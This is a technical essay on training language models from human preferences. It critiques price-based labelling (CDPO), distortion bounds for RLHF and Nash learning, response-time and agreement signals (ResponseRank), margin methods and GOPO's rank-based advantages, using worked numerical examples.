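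For training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the prices to have the same standard deviation as Bradley-Terry gaps. Even if they did the same for this test, matching the spreads wouldn't make it fair. Suppose both models' gaps are equally informative, each with a correlation of 0.3 with the new prices, and all the gaps and prices average zero. The price-trained model can reduce its error by predicting small gaps, which is the best strategy when predictions are uncertain. If the choice-trained model's gaps have the same spread as the prices, the price-trained model's error will be 35% lower. If their spread is 37% larger than that of the prices, it will be 56% lower, which is the whole reported difference. A fairer test would compare correlations, or first multiply the choice-trained model's gaps by the constant that fits best on separate data.

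Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict Bradley-Terry, because the model implies a logistic distribution of values and the prices are more concentrated in the middle, with thinner tails. But they confuse two distributions. The logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes the noise in choices between two particular responses, and the model allows any distribution of gaps in value across different pairs.

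A developer could assemble a dataset in which every pair has a true utility gap of exactly 1. People would choose the better response 73% of the time, just as Bradley-Terry predicts, and accurate prices would all be the same. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the choice rule from the distribution of gaps. Choices follow Bradley-Terry for a given utility gap, but the gaps can have any distribution within fixed limits. Testing Bradley-Terry would require repeated choices on the same pairs, which CardinalPrefs doesn't have.

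### What the three experiments found

The first experiment tested whether the methods agreed with people's judgments of whole models. Whitfill and Slocum made pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which was better overall. Training could change only the weight each model got in a mixture of the two, and a method counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred.

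| Cases | Trained on prices | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, training on choices picks the model that wins more prompts, and training on prices picks the one with the higher total price. Choices alone did quite well when measured by total price, which shows that the theorem's worst case is far from ordinary prompts.

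The percentages for the 48 disagreements add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as correct when the labeller was indifferent. They correspond to 44 correct answers for prices and 16 for choices, so labellers must have been indifferent in 12 cases. In the other 36, prices were right 32 times and choices 4 times. This is the best evidence in the paper that people can state useful prices. However, a labeller who has just priced three differences might choose a model by adding up the prices, which would favour CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several ways of assigning the labelling and expanded the one with promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

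The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of responses, and the researchers gave CDPO the difference between the scores but gave DPO only the winner. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each kind of data and scored its new responses with a reward model. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences. CDPO had improved more after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after more than 14,000.

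Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would still be better with a tenth as much data. But 2,000 is a seventh of 14,000, not a tenth, and the simulated prices had none of the errors people make. The experiment shows how much a method benefits from knowing the exact size of each difference.

The third experiment trained the same kind of language model on the real prices. The table gives its results on new pairs and on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult requests that Wang and colleagues also used.

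| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did no better on the average pair, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as one would hope from training on prices. Weighting by price favours a method trained on prices, so the importance weights, which came from the language model Claude, are a more independent check.

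The results are fragile, though. Most are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two results for style exactly match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so they may come from very few pairs. When the researchers changed $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, CDPO's first score rose to 65.0% and DPO's was 50.0%. With $\beta=0.25$, both scored 34.0%, worse than guessing. CDPO stayed ahead on the weighted measures at every setting, but its lead ranged from 2 to 28 points.

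On Arena-Hard, CDPO won almost 55% more often than DPO, by the paper's calculation. Both models lost nearly every comparison with GPT-4, so this is equivalent to about 30 wins against 19. If every win counted equally and the two results were independent, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Arena-Hard is also a poor test of the method's purpose, because it doesn't give important prompts more weight than trivial ones. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

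### Hypothetical money and unequal wealth

The labellers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum would have preferred real ones but found them difficult to arrange for language model responses, and they cite research suggesting that people give similar answers in both cases.

That research gives their choice moderate support. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that measured hypothetical and actual payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35, well below the factor of two or three that many people assumed. But the ratios were severely skewed, and some were far higher.

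Exaggerating every price by the same factor would do no harm, since multiplying them all by 1.35 leaves the ratios between rewards unchanged. Exaggeration is a problem when it varies with the kind of improvement. For example, if labellers state twice what they would pay for better style but 1.2 times what they would pay for better facts, training gives style too much weight.

Asking directly for a price seems reasonable. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* compared ways of measuring hypothetical prices across 77 studies. Marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods, which infer a price from other answers, were more accurate. But according to *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's institute, IfM, indirect methods overestimated real prices by 10 percentage points more than direct methods did. These studies covered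 consumer goods, which people have practice in buying, whereas hardly anyone has bought a slightly clearer paragraph.

Differences in wealth are harder to correct. A dollar usually matters less to a rich person, who will therefore offer more dollars for the same benefit. In the earlier college chatbot example, 80% of users lost 1 unit of utility from hearing about a grant and 20% gained 20 units. If everyone valued a dollar at 1 unit, the average price would be \$3.20 in favour of mentioning the grant. But the students who gain are the poorer ones. If a dollar is worth more than 5 units to them and still 1 unit to the others, they offer less than \$4 each, and the average price is against mentioning it.

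Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. Suppose one labeller's prices are 10, 20 and 30 cents and another's are \$10, \$20 and \$30. The division makes the two sets of prices identical. That is right if the second labeller is a hundred times less careful with money, but wrong if the responses matter a hundred times more to them. We can't tell from the prices which is true. The theorem doesn't settle it either. It allows a change of unit for one developer's preferences, but using a different unit for each labeller changes how much each one's opinion counts.

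### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns one developer choosing between prompts. A related problem arises when many users want different responses to the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that comparisons can then rank the responses incorrectly by average utility, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much utility can be lost as a result.

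The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the best possible average utility. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user chooses A over B according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, with probability $\sigma\big(k(u_A-u_B)\big)$. The larger $k$ is, the more reliably people choose the option that is better for them.

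If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for $k=1$, 2.53 for $k=5$ and 5.00 for $k=10$. More users don't reduce it.

As an example of the loss with $k=5$, suppose 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 97.5% get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. The small group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the large group chooses it 48.8% of the time, so A's overall share is 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the comparisons don't distinguish A from the other responses. But A's average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other response.

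This happens because the logistic curve flattens out as the utility difference grows. The utility difference is 100 times as large in the small group as in the large group, but it moves the chance of choosing A only about 39 times as far from 50%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes the general point that two populations can produce the same win rates and have different average utilities unless the link function is a straight line.

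RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly $k$ when $k$ is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a response C that the starting model almost never gives, so the limit leaves the trained policy with only A and B. Most users get some benefit from A and none from B, but they nearly always prefer C to either. Because a tiny group loves B, B beats C slightly more often than A does. RLHF therefore scores B above A and puts almost all the probability on B, although A has a far higher average utility.

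Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in every case. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in comparisons, instead of giving each response a score. It can't recover the missing information about strength of preference, but it avoids the extra losses that come from forcing inconsistent comparisons into a single set of scores.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-off group of users, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, a loss of about a fifth. A version that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Both losses are far smaller than in the exponential example, although four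 coffees are a much easier problem than open-ended text.

The bound also shows why Whitfill and Slocum's assumption of noiseless choices matters so much. Distortion increases as people choose more reliably, and Brodkey and colleagues point out that perfectly reliable choices do not reveal how strong anyone's preference is. With very noisy choices the bound approaches 1, but each comparison is then close to a coin toss, so a developer would need a great many of them.

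### Getting strength without prices

Repeated comparisons by the same person would solve the problem in principle. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many comparisons each person must make on a given task to rank models by average utility. Simply averaging fitted Bradley-Terry gaps requires a number of comparisons that grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. Better methods require only about $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can improve on that rate.

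If a person chose A in $W$ of $d$ comparisons, one of the better methods estimates their gap as $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $H_W=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1W$ and $H_0=0$. The table shows the average estimate, in Bradley-Terry units, for people whose true gap is 1 or 3.

| Comparisons per person | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.45 |

With one comparison each, people who care three times as much appear to care only twice as much. Ten comparisons each remove most of the error, but few users provide that many. A Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread across many different tasks. The method also treats repeated choices as independent, but someone who sees the same two responses ten times will probably remember their first choice.

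Response times might reveal strength of preference from a single choice. Echenique and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence about two options until the evidence reaches a threshold. A larger difference in utility makes the evidence build up faster, so the person answers sooner. If half of a population strongly prefers A and half strongly prefers B, their choices look the same as those of a population that doesn't care, but they answer faster.

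Choices and response times together provably recover the average utility difference, even with one anonymous choice per person. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, this method outperformed estimates from choices alone. It assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, so a cautious person who cares a lot can look like a quick person who is nearly indifferent. Language model responses also take time to read, so a slow answer might mean only that the responses were long.

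## ResponseRank: putting comparisons in order of strength

Response times can indicate which of two preferences is stronger even when they are a poor measure of how strong each one is. If an annotator takes two seconds to compare one pair of responses and eight to compare another, the first preference is probably stronger, though not necessarily four times as strong. ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains reward models on this kind of order. The meaning of "strength" depends on the signal used to order the preferences, which can be how quickly annotators choose, how much they agree, or how strong they say their preferences are.

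### Ordering the differences

Suppose response A has a utility of 1, C has a utility of 0, and B has an unknown utility $b$ between them. If A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C, then $1-b>b$, so $b$ is below 0.5. Now suppose a fourth response, D, has a utility of 0.5. If D's lead over B is smaller than B's lead over C, then $b$ is above 0.25. Each further question of this kind halves the range, so ten answers would locate $b$ to within about 0.001.

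Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved that a complete order of differences fixes utility up to its zero and unit, which makes it an interval scale. The proof assumes eleven axioms. One requires differences to add up consistently. If the step from A to B is no larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is no larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C is no larger than the step from D to F. Another axiom requires a midpoint between any two items. No finite set of items with different utilities can meet that requirement, because every midpoint creates two smaller intervals that also need midpoints. Suppes and Winet expected a larger set of items to come closer to meeting it.

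With only A, B and C, there is only one question to ask, and after the answer B could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The answer distinguishes utilities of 100, 2 and 1 from 3, 2.9 and 1, which a ranking can't do, but it doesn't distinguish 100, 2 and 1 from 4, 2 and 1.

Ordering improvements also requires less of annotators than pricing them. Suppes and Winet suggested comparing differences by what someone would pay to replace one item with a better one. They assumed only that people pay more for larger improvements, whereas Whitfill and Slocum assume that the price is proportional to the improvement. The order can also include improvements on different prompts. The two developers who agreed about the better medical answer and the better poem would disagree about which improvement was larger, so asking them that question would distinguish them. Finding out whether ten improvements in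 style outweigh the medical one would require comparing more items.

The theorem assumes that the strength of a preference is the difference between two utilities. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that if we replace every utility $u$ with $e^u$ and measure strength by ratios instead, the order of strengths stays the same. But the replacement can change how gambles are ranked by average utility. If A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, B ranks above a coin toss between A and C, which averages 0.5. After the replacement, their utilities are 2.72, 1.82 and 1, and the coin toss ranks above B with an average of 1.86. So even a complete order of strengths isn't enough to establish that average reward is the right thing to maximise.

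### From response times to rewards

ResponseRank first groups comparisons so that the signal should mean the same thing throughout each group. For response times, a group might contain only one annotator's comparisons, since a slow reader may spend longer on an obvious choice than a fast reader spends on a close one.

Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor, an imaginary comparison with a fixed score of 0, at the bottom. The reward model then predicts how far the preferred response leads in each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with four comparisons:

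| Comparison | Response time | Possible lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | None | 0 |

To fit the leads to the order, the method uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, taking the top item from the whole list, the next from those that remain, and so on. If the items have scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$ from top to bottom, the probability of the ranking is

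$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{s_k}}$$

Here each score is the lead in one comparison. Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long, so in practice the method would put them in separate rankings. In a ranking of comparisons 1, 2 and 4 and the anchor, the three choices have probabilities of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.62. These multiply to 0.16, so the loss is −log(0.16), or about 1.84. If the model instead gave the fastest comparison a lead of 0.5 and the slowest a lead of 1.7, the loss would be 3.27, even though the model would still score the right response higher every time.

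The anchor lets the reward model learn which response is preferred, because a comparison can rank reliably above 0 only if the model scores the preferred response higher. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes $\sigma(s)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, so developers can include comparisons that have no response time.

Suppes and Winet's axioms also separate size from direction by treating the step from x to y as equal to the step from y to x. Baccelli and Mongin call this absurd as an account of preference, since it would make a person indifferent between moving up and moving down. But it suits ResponseRank, because the speed of an answer doesn't show which response the annotator chose.

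The order alone still does not determine the sizes of the leads. If a ranking contains two comparisons and the anchor, and the stronger lead is fixed at 4, the loss is lowest when the weaker lead is $\tfrac12\log(e^4+1)$, or 2.01. This holds whether the slower answer took a tenth of a second longer or a minute longer. Rankings of three responses produce the same pull towards halfway under Bradley-Terry. More precise estimates have to come from many rankings that involve similar responses, and from how often their orders conflict.

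### Scoring the gaps

Accuracy can't show whether a model has learned the sizes of differences, so Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It takes random pairs of responses and correlates the true gaps with the predicted ones, ignoring which response is ahead:

$$\text{PDC}=\mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\;|\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true utility and $\hat u$ is the model's score. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the PDC. For example, if three responses have utilities of 4, 3 and 1, scores of 8, 6 and 2 get a PDC of 1. Scores of −4, −3 and −1 also get a PDC of 1, even though they put every pair in the wrong order.

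A PDC of 0 means that the predicted gaps carry no information about the true ones, and Kaufmann and colleagues present this baseline as independent of accuracy. In their demonstration, they shuffle the gaps freely. A reward model's gaps can't vary that freely, because the model gives each response one score. If A is above B and B is above C, the gap between A and C has to be the largest. Good ordering therefore raises the PDC by itself. If true utilities are normally distributed, a model that orders responses perfectly and spaces them in equal percentile steps gets a PDC of 0.94. With exponentially distributed utilities, it gets 0.71. A higher PDC is therefore good evidence of better spacing only when the models being compared order responses about equally well.

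### Simulated annotators

Computing the PDC requires true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues used it on simulated data. A random neural network assigned utilities to items with 20 attributes. Five groups of simulated annotators, each group with its own speed, then compared the items. Kaufmann and colleagues trained each reward model on at most 50 comparisons. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

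| How the simulation made choices | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better item | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Gradual build-up of evidence | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's full-data results with 61% to 83% of the data, or about 31 to 42 comparisons instead of 50. Both measures rose together, so some of the PDC gain probably comes from better ordering.

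The gain depended on reliable response times. When the researchers shuffled the times, the PDC fell to between 0.23 and 0.27, about half of Bradley-Terry's. Ranking everyone's comparisons together instead of within groups also did worse than Bradley-Terry, which uses no order of strength.

Another method converted each response time directly into a utility gap, using the exact formula that had generated the times. Without speed differences or noise, it slightly beat ResponseRank, with a PDC of 0.70 against 0.66. With speed differences, its PDC fell to 0.23. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so it loses the distances between them but doesn't need to know the formula.

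A further experiment, on three simulated robots and a driving task, used the true rewards to put the comparisons in order. Policies trained with ResponseRank finished with higher average rewards than those trained with Bradley-Terry on three of the four tasks, but with five runs per method, most of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Human annotators

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of language model responses and labels from 227 annotators. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. Two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen preference per pair and ordered the comparisons by different signals. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

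| Source of the order | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% | |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6% | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | +0.6 |
| Random | 47.7% | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2% | −5.4 |

The gain from stated strength could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Stated strength had only two degrees, clear and slight, so the method could rank at most two comparisons together. A third of the comparisons had no partner, so the method trained on them as plain Bradley-Terry pairs.

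Agreement is the only signal that gave a convincing gain, but it used four times as many labels per pair. The model matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs, which still took 2.8 times as many labels. A developer with that budget could label new pairs instead. Doubling the number of pairs raised Bradley-Terry's own score from 46.2% to 52.6%, although the score had levelled off by the end.

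Ordering comparisons by strength seems to be a good way to use the extra labels. When the researchers turned the same agreement scores into soft labels for the Bradley-Terry loss, the gain was 0.5 points (p = 0.314). But the order has to be fairly accurate. When they shuffled half the agreement scores, the model did worse than Bradley-Terry, though rankings of only two comparisons were much less affected.

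### Why response time failed on MultiPref

MultiPref's response times cover the whole task. Annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and wrote justifications, so a long time might mean only that someone had a lot to explain. Time mostly followed the length of the text, with a typical correlation of 0.47 within one annotator's comparisons. Its correlation with agreement was only −0.08, and grouping comparisons by length as well as by annotator weakened it to −0.05. Agreement isn't the same as strength, but response times performed no better than a random order, which makes them hardly usable as a signal of strength.

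In theory, response times should be most useful where choices are least informative. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence-gathering model as Echenique and colleagues. If the utility gap is $d$, the noise has unit variance and the decision thresholds are at ½ and −½, the probability of choosing the better response is $\sigma(d)$, as in Bradley-Terry, and the average response time is $\tanh(d/2)/(2d)$.

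| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time, arbitrary units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.151 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.042 |

When the gap grows from 6 to 12, the choices barely change but the average time halves. If $p$ is the chance of choosing the better response and $t$ is the average time, then $(2p-1)/t=2d$. This ratio stays proportional to the gap even when the gap is large, whereas $p$ flattens, which makes large gaps hard to estimate from choices alone.

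*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) estimates utilities from this kind of ratio, averaging over repeated answers to the same question. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that such methods need substantially less data than methods that use only choices, and develops a loss in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite food-choice experiments in which people decided faster when their preferences were stronger. Choosing between two snacks takes little reading and no written justification, so most of the time goes into the decision. A fair test for language models would record the moment of choice separately, preferably on short responses.

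### Strength or popularity

The agreement score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as ½, subtracts the votes for the other response and divides by four. The score is therefore 0.5 both when four people slightly prefer the same response and when three people clearly prefer one response and a fourth clearly prefers the other. It combines popularity with stated strength and does not measure importance.

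Agreement can also violate the axioms that make an order of differences informative. Baccelli and Mongin retell an example by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a boy can hardly decide between a pony and either of two bicycles, but always takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If he picks the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that he will take the better bicycle over the ordinary one 60% of the time instead of 100%.

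Language model responses can easily follow this pattern. Suppose two versions of an answer differ by one typo, and a third answer takes a completely different approach. Annotators might split almost evenly when comparing the third answer with either version, but all prefer the version without the typo to the one with it. If we ordered the three comparisons by agreement, the typo would count as the largest difference, although it is probably the least important.

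Popularity is the right target for some purposes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) want a reward model to predict what share of users would prefer a response, and they treat agreement as the strength of the group's preference. Because several human labels per pair cost too much, they had a language model judge each training pair ten times and used the size of the majority as a margin. An 8-to-2 vote gives a margin of 0.6, and an even split gives 0. Their evaluation matches their aim, since it compares the reward model's predictions with people's estimates of the shares. The correlation between the two rose from 0.38 to 0.49, though on only 50 pairs, taken from datasets the reward model hadn't trained on.

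RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model picks the right answer. Agreement could help with that just by showing which labels are reliable, as grades may do when they scale the loss. The three-point gain is therefore good evidence that agreement improves ordering, but weak evidence that it recovers how much the differences matter.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Another option is to ask for the order directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing an annotator two comparisons, possibly from different prompts, and asking in which one the contrast between the better and worse response is more pronounced. If $d_s$ is the preferred response's lead in the stronger comparison and $d_w$ its lead in the weaker one, the loss is

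$$-\log\sigma\big(d_s-d_w\big)$$

The weaker lead, $d_w$, acts as a margin for the stronger. Training treats it as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by making the weaker lead negative, which would reverse that preference. ResponseRank guards against this reversal with its anchor. Chittepu and colleagues put their loss into DPO and limited the margin to between 0 and 10 because training was unstable without a limit.

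When two comparisons are paired, the model learns the direction of only the stronger one, so the choice of pairs matters. With random pairs, a comparison stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one nine times as often as a comparison stronger than only 10%. The alternative, called iterative sampling, makes every comparison the stronger one equally often.

They tested both on UltraFeedback, where language models had scored the responses, and used the score differences to decide which preference was stronger. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model. The win rates are based on judgments by another reward model, UltraRM.

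| Training method | Accuracy on new pairs | Correlation with score differences | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | |
| Score differences as margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Order of strength, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Order of strength, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling produced by far the best accuracy but the worst correlation with the score differences, and its policy was weaker than random sampling's. Its reward model ranked more of the close pairs correctly but made more mistakes on the clear ones. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who chooses reward models by accuracy alone.

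It is odd that the order of the differences works as well as their exact sizes. The reason may be that a 3-point difference in UltraFeedback's scores needn't correspond to 3 units of DPO's reward, whereas the order-based margins come from the model's own rewards. The order-based methods also had twice as many training examples as plain DPO, which may account for some of their advantage.

In a more realistic test, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which preferences were stronger, with 5,000 preferences from the same dataset. The resulting policy beat plain DPO 65% of the time, while the policy trained with score differences as margins beat it 58% of the time. But the correlation between the policy's rewards and the score differences was only slightly higher than plain DPO's, at 0.14 against 0.12. If the policy improved because it had learned strength of preference, one would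 expect that correlation to rise more.

No people answered the question in either experiment. Chittepu and colleagues argue that comparing two preferences requires less precision than giving scores, and they cite research in which comparative judgments were more reliable than rating scales. But an annotator has to read four responses instead of two, and may have to weigh a medical answer against a poem. The wording of the question would also matter. A glaring typo can make a pronounced contrast without being important, so a developer who cares about importance should ask which improvement matters more.

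## GOPO: training a policy on ranks alone

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) discards the gaps between rewards, which most of the methods so far try to make more informative. A reward model still scores every response, but policy training uses only the order of the scores, and a fixed rule sets the spacing. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, they judge which response is better more reliably than they judge by how much.

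The advantages that GOPO calculates measure how often a response would beat another response from the same policy. Like normal scores, they don't measure strength of preference in any of the three senses.

### From rewards to advantages

GOPO changes one step of GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. For a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, GRPO's advantages are the standardised rewards:

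$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A clipping rule limits how much one update can change a response's probability, and the usual KL penalty applies. GOPO keeps both but calculates the advantage from the response's place in the group, $\rho_i$, which is 1 for the best response and $G$ for the worst:

$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

The table applies both rules to the earlier email and medicine prompts, with the ideal judge's marks as rewards.

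| Place | Email: mark | Email: GRPO | Medicine: mark | Medicine: GRPO | Both: GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81 | 1.41 | 90 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Second | 80.5 | 0.71 | 88 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Third | 80 | 0 | 87 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fourth | 79.5 | −0.71 | 85 | 0.43 | −1 |
| Fifth | 79 | −1.41 | 2 | −2.00 | −2 |

On the medicine prompt, GOPO discourages the fourth answer half as strongly as the lethal one, whereas GRPO encourages it.

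### Why GOPO climbs a win rate

If a response beats $B$ of the other $G-1$ responses in its group, its place is $G-B$. Putting this into GOPO's formula gives an advantage of $4B/(G-1)-2$. The other responses are independent samples from the same policy, so if $F$ is the chance that the response beats a fresh sample, $B$ averages $(G-1)F$. The expected advantage is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A]=4F-2$$

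for any group size. $F$ is the Borda count again, with the policy's own responses as the competitors.

Suppose an update changes the current policy $\pi$ slightly, to $\pi'$. Without clipping or the KL penalty, GOPO moves the policy in the direction that most increases the average of $4F-2$ over responses from $\pi'$, with $F$ still calculated from $\pi$. The average of $F$ over those responses is the chance that a response from $\pi'$ beats one from $\pi$. So GOPO optimizes the win rate against the current policy, whereas GRPO, apart from its division by the standard deviation, optimizes mean reward.

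The opponent changes at every step, so beating each opponent in turn doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Suppose training can only change how often a policy uses three writing styles. The first style gets rewards of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. All three average 5, but GOPO could keep moving the policy from one style to another indefinitely. This can't happen if training can adjust every response separately, because a response with a higher reward always has a larger expected advantage, so its probability rises relative to those of lower-reward responses.

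### A disaster and a small improvement

Suppose a policy gives a disastrous response (reward −10) on 10% of attempts, an ordinary one (reward 0) on 80%, and a slightly better one (reward 1) on 10%. Many responses will tie, so let tied responses share their average rank, which counts a tie as half a win. The table shows the average advantage of each response, assuming a large group for GRPO.

| Reward | Probability | Chance of beating a fresh sample | GRPO | GOPO |
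|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −2.99 | −1.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 1.8 |

Under GRPO, replacing a disaster with an ordinary response is worth ten times as much as replacing an ordinary response with the slightly better one, as in the original rewards. Under GOPO, the two changes are worth the same.

This can reverse the direction of training. Suppose an update would make disasters 1 percentage point rarer, the slightly better response 2 points rarer, and ordinary responses 3 points more common. Mean reward would rise by 0.08. But the new policy would win only 49.6% of comparisons with the old one, so GOPO would push against the update.

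This conflict disappears when there are only two possible rewards, such as correct and incorrect. If tied responses share their average rank, each response's GOPO advantage in a group of eight is exactly 16/7 times its reward minus the group's mean reward, so the win rate and the mean reward rise together.

As with normal scores, ignoring the size of the −10 helps if it is the reward model's mistake and hurts if it isn't. Choi and colleagues' general point about comparisons doesn't show which case is more common, because a Bradley-Terry model also learns something about reward gaps when annotators disagree.

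### Prompts on different scales

Neither method preserves differences in scale between prompts. If one group of two responses has rewards of 0.01 and 0, and another has rewards of 100 and 0, GRPO gives both groups advantages of 1 and −1, and GOPO gives both 2 and −2. GRPO keeps the ratios of reward gaps within a prompt, but it discards any common unit across prompts, such as one a developer obtained by asking annotators for prices. Both methods therefore face the problem behind Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem, that wins on separate prompts don't show which prompts matter more.

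One argument for erasing these differences is that raw scores on different prompts aren't comparable. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude this in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* because reward models learn only from comparisons within a prompt. This is true of the scores' levels, but less clearly true of the gaps between scores on the same prompt, because a given Bradley-Terry gap is supposed to mean the same chance of winning on every prompt.

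They use $F$ to decide whether a chatbot should generate more responses while the user waits. If the best response so far beats 90% of fresh samples, drawing four more raises that figure by 1.8 percentage points on average. The system weighs this gain against the extra seconds and computation. The gain is the same whether the prompt asks for an email summary or the dose of a medicine, so the user of a medical chatbot would wait no longer for a better answer than someone who wants an email summarized.

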